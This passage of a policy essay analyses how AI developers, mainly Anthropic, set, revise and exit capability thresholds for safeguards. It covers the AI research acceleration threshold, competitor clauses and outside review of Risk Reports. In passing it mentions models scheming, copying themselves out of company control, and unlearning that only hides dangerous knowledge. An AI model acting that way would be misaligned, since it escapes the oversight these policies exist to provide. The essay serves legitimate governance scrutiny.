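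Of these approaches, the bank rule is the closest fit for a noisy capability test, but its timescale is too long for AI. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra as its leading model after 75 days, so if a rule required a year of low scores, most models would be replaced before they could meet it. Counting assessments would work better than counting months, provided the count carries over from one version to the next.

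### What companies do without an exit rule

None of the leading developers' published policies appears to contain a hysteresis rule. In practice, some companies have hardly let safeguards lapse. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, though the details of those protections may change. OpenAI had kept its High safeguards in biology for fourteen months by the time it released Astra, and Google left Gemini 3 Pro's safeguards in place after the model fell below an alert threshold.

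A promise never to relax safeguards is a hysteresis rule with an exit score of zero. It keeps safeguards from switching on and off, and it adds little burden while each new model is stronger than the last. But it gives no guidance about a smaller model, and it protects only the safeguards it names. A developer can lift any other precaution after one low score without breaking a written commitment.

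### Smaller successors and retrained versions

A hysteresis rule also has to define what counts as the same model. If it covers each model separately, a developer can leave the category by retraining the model slightly and giving it a new name.

Companies judge successors case by case, often by comparing them with their strongest model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says the model is the most capable Sonnet so far but does not advance the company's frontier beyond its larger Opus and Mythos models. Anthropic likewise reported that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, the company's strongest generally available model, and that Opus 5 fell below the threshold for automated AI research.

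Under Anthropic's policy, a public release requires an extra risk analysis between regular reports only if the new model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has already analysed in public. This spares the company needless paperwork on weak models, but a new model can be weaker overall than its predecessor and still be better at one dangerous task.

Claude Mythos 5.1 was a closer call. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model was below the threshold for novel biological weapons, and released it with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. On a test of running influence campaigns, a helpful-only version scored within the range Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. These are good reasons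 to distrust the score, but they don't show that the model is below the Tier 2 threshold. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, an inconclusive result would count in favour of safeguards.

A sensible default would depend on how the developer made the model. A model fine-tuned or distilled from one above the threshold would keep its parent's safeguards until it passed the exit tests, since it may retain much of the parent's ability. A small model trained independently would inherit no safeguards. Taylor and colleagues warned that shallow unlearning may only hide dangerous knowledge, so retrained versions need particular care if the developer tried to remove it.

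### From threshold to checkpoint

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, treated the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a reason for ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would no longer automatically need stronger safeguards, but Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its work on safeguards.

Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that these abilities, at the level it first described, didn't require ASL-3. In the same revision it added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. By then Anthropic had already replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test, and it conceded that someone could read the old policy as requiring a policy change for that replacement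 too.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the revision, objected that the new policy briefly mentioned autonomous replication but otherwise did not cover scheming or models copying themselves out of the company's control. The old policy was meant to contain models as well as protect them from theft.

The checkpoint is a reasonable idea because, like an alert threshold, it triggers more testing for a borderline model. Anthropic's explanation is also believable, since a company writing the first policy of its kind was bound to get some levels wrong. But the changelog gives the conclusion that ASL-3 was unnecessary without the evidence for it, so outsiders can't check it.

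### Redefining the AI research threshold

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research more often. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, with a lower level for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but added that confidently ruling out that level was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy, which removed the entry-level threshold.

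The remaining threshold was for fully automating research or dramatically accelerating it. The rewrite described acceleration as compressing two years of AI progress into one. This could mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic settled on the first meaning.

The policy gives an example in which, in a normal year, training computation triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Two years of progress in one would be 81-fold growth (9 × 9). If computation still only triples, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to reach that, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. If AI only doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would grow 9-fold and effective compute 27-fold, which is 1.5 times the normal pace and well short of the threshold.

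In July Anthropic narrowed the definition again. If progress would have slowed to 3-fold a year without AI tools, and the tools keep it at 9-fold, AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't count, because progress must also be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period the company has seen without significant help from AI. It reasons that the threshold is meant to catch the start of self-reinforcing progress, and a steady pace might just continue.

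That reasoning fits the danger of an explosion in capabilities, but is less suited to the threshold's other purposes. The associated safeguards are also supposed to stop thieves, insiders and the models themselves from misusing an automated research workforce, which would be just as dangerous if progress in the field were otherwise slowing down.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. As Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, puts that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Both can be true because the acceleration test applies to a trend and allows Anthropic to act on what it expects.

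### Learning or moving the goalposts

Developers have to be able to correct their thresholds. Mowshowitz, who thinks companies change them too readily, accepts this and points out that if nobody could relax a rule, nobody would dare to write a strict one. He objects to changes made in response to a pending event. He expects a company whose model technically crosses a threshold, but seems harmless, to modify the threshold or find another way around it. He would prefer companies to honour the commitment and accept some real disadvantages, even when they have come to think the commitment is mistaken.

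Outsiders can look at when a company made a change, what reason it gave, and whether the change made the threshold harder to reach.

| Anthropic's change | Timing | Stated reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024: replication becomes a checkpoint | During a general revision | The ability doesn't require ASL-3 | Looser |
| February 2026: entry-level research threshold dropped | Two weeks after Anthropic said it was hard to rule out | General case for a rewrite: one company can't control industry-wide risk | Looser |
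| April 2026: pace of progress, not productivity | Five weeks after the rewrite | Readers found the wording unclear | Harder to reach than on the other reading |
| May 2026: novel weapons threshold revised | Between Risk Reports | Closer match to the threat | Narrower, in Mowshowitz's view |
| July 2026: steady progress excluded | One week before the date the next Risk Report covered | The threshold should capture self-reinforcing progress | Harder to reach |

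All four changes in 2026 went in the same direction. If honest corrections were equally likely to go either way, four in a row would match one time in eight. The actual probability is higher, because a company that sets its first thresholds cautiously should expect to relax more of them than it tightens. Anthropic also added thresholds in 2024 and 2025.

The timing in February looks worst, because Anthropic removed a threshold just as it was losing the ability to show that its models were below it. But the main duty attached to that threshold largely survived. Once a model crossed it, the company had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had already committed to writing reports making this case for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold, and the new policy covers the same risk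 in its Risk Reports.

The July change came when the company's own estimates were very close to the line. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models as of 15 July, and its public version put the acceleration from AI below a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version had a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, and also included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, so an error of 1.5% would close the gap.

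Anthropic declared the threshold met four months after making it harder to reach, which is the best evidence that it didn't change the threshold just to avoid meeting it. If it had only wanted to stay below the threshold, it could have used the same uncertainty as a reason to wait.

These cases would be easier to judge if developers applied a new definition only to models whose assessment starts after the change. Reporting results under both the old and new definitions during the changeover would also help, as it would with Google's alert thresholds. It would have shown readers of the August report whether the July wording affected the result. Legislators can go further and set in advance how a threshold will change. The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users represents a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission adjusts it only when the population has changed by at least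 5%. Nobody has an equally simple formula for dangerous capability, but a policy could at least list the kinds of evidence that would justify raising a threshold.

### When rivals have weaker safeguards

A company can also keep its threshold but relax the requirements for models that cross it. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Under Google DeepMind's vaguer February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of safeguards "may depend" on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

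These clauses exist because, when anyone can download an equally dangerous model with no safeguards, a developer that restricts its own model burdens its customers and stops few attackers. But the clauses could let the least careful developer set everyone's standard. Suppose three companies have safeguards that stop 90%, 80% and 40% of attacks. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the first two may both drop to just above 40%, provided they can argue that the overall risk hardly changes. Once one of them has done so, the other can make that argument more easily.

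If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that others pose the same risk anyway when it decides to go ahead, it must compare its safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. In that case, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who appoint some of the directors, must both approve the Risk Report. Ordinarily, only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve it.

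Anthropic has also made commitments in the opposite direction. If it has a model above the AI research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development or deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match them. In the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and one of them is careless, neither commitment applies. A week after Anthropic's filing, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, so clear evidence of a long lead will be hard to find.

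GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about these constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow. It also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Who decides

In the legal examples, a company can't release itself from its duties. The Commission ends a designation, and a bank's accounts determine its tier. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the leading role in both applying the threshold and redefining it. They decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and they propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

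Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July, was still the newest in mid-November. It requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over the AI research threshold and leaves out so much from its public version that a reader couldn't meaningfully assess the conclusions. A near-miss model fails the first condition, so review isn't mandatory however heavily the company redacts the report. Anthropic's conclusion that a model is below the threshold therefore removes the requirement for outside review, even though that conclusion most needs checking.

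November's announcement may not change this. The policy applies the first condition to individual models, and Anthropic has declared the threshold met based on models it hasn't yet named. If the policy is read literally, the company is over the threshold even though every model it has released is under it, and a report on those released models still wouldn't need a review.

Since April the trust has been able to request a review anyway. Mowshowitz notes that it had not requested one for the August report and thinks it should next time.

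Anthropic invited outsiders to examine that report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it removed nothing. Reviewers examined the research section more thoroughly, with access to extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

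That is a useful second opinion on a near miss, and no rule required it. But it came late. METR published on 5 November, 113 days after the date the report covered and five days before Anthropic declared the threshold met. Readers also can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study published the same day, is missing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That concern is legitimate, but it is strongest when a model is close to this threshold, so the public will tend to see the least evidence in the cases that are hardest to judge.

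Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must justify their systems' safety and whether their arguments are good enough. Until a third party has that authority, the company could lower the trigger for review. Its policy already suggests that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible. If outside review had been mandatory at an estimated acceleration factor of 1.5, or whenever the company couldn't rule out a factor of 2, the August report would have met both conditions.
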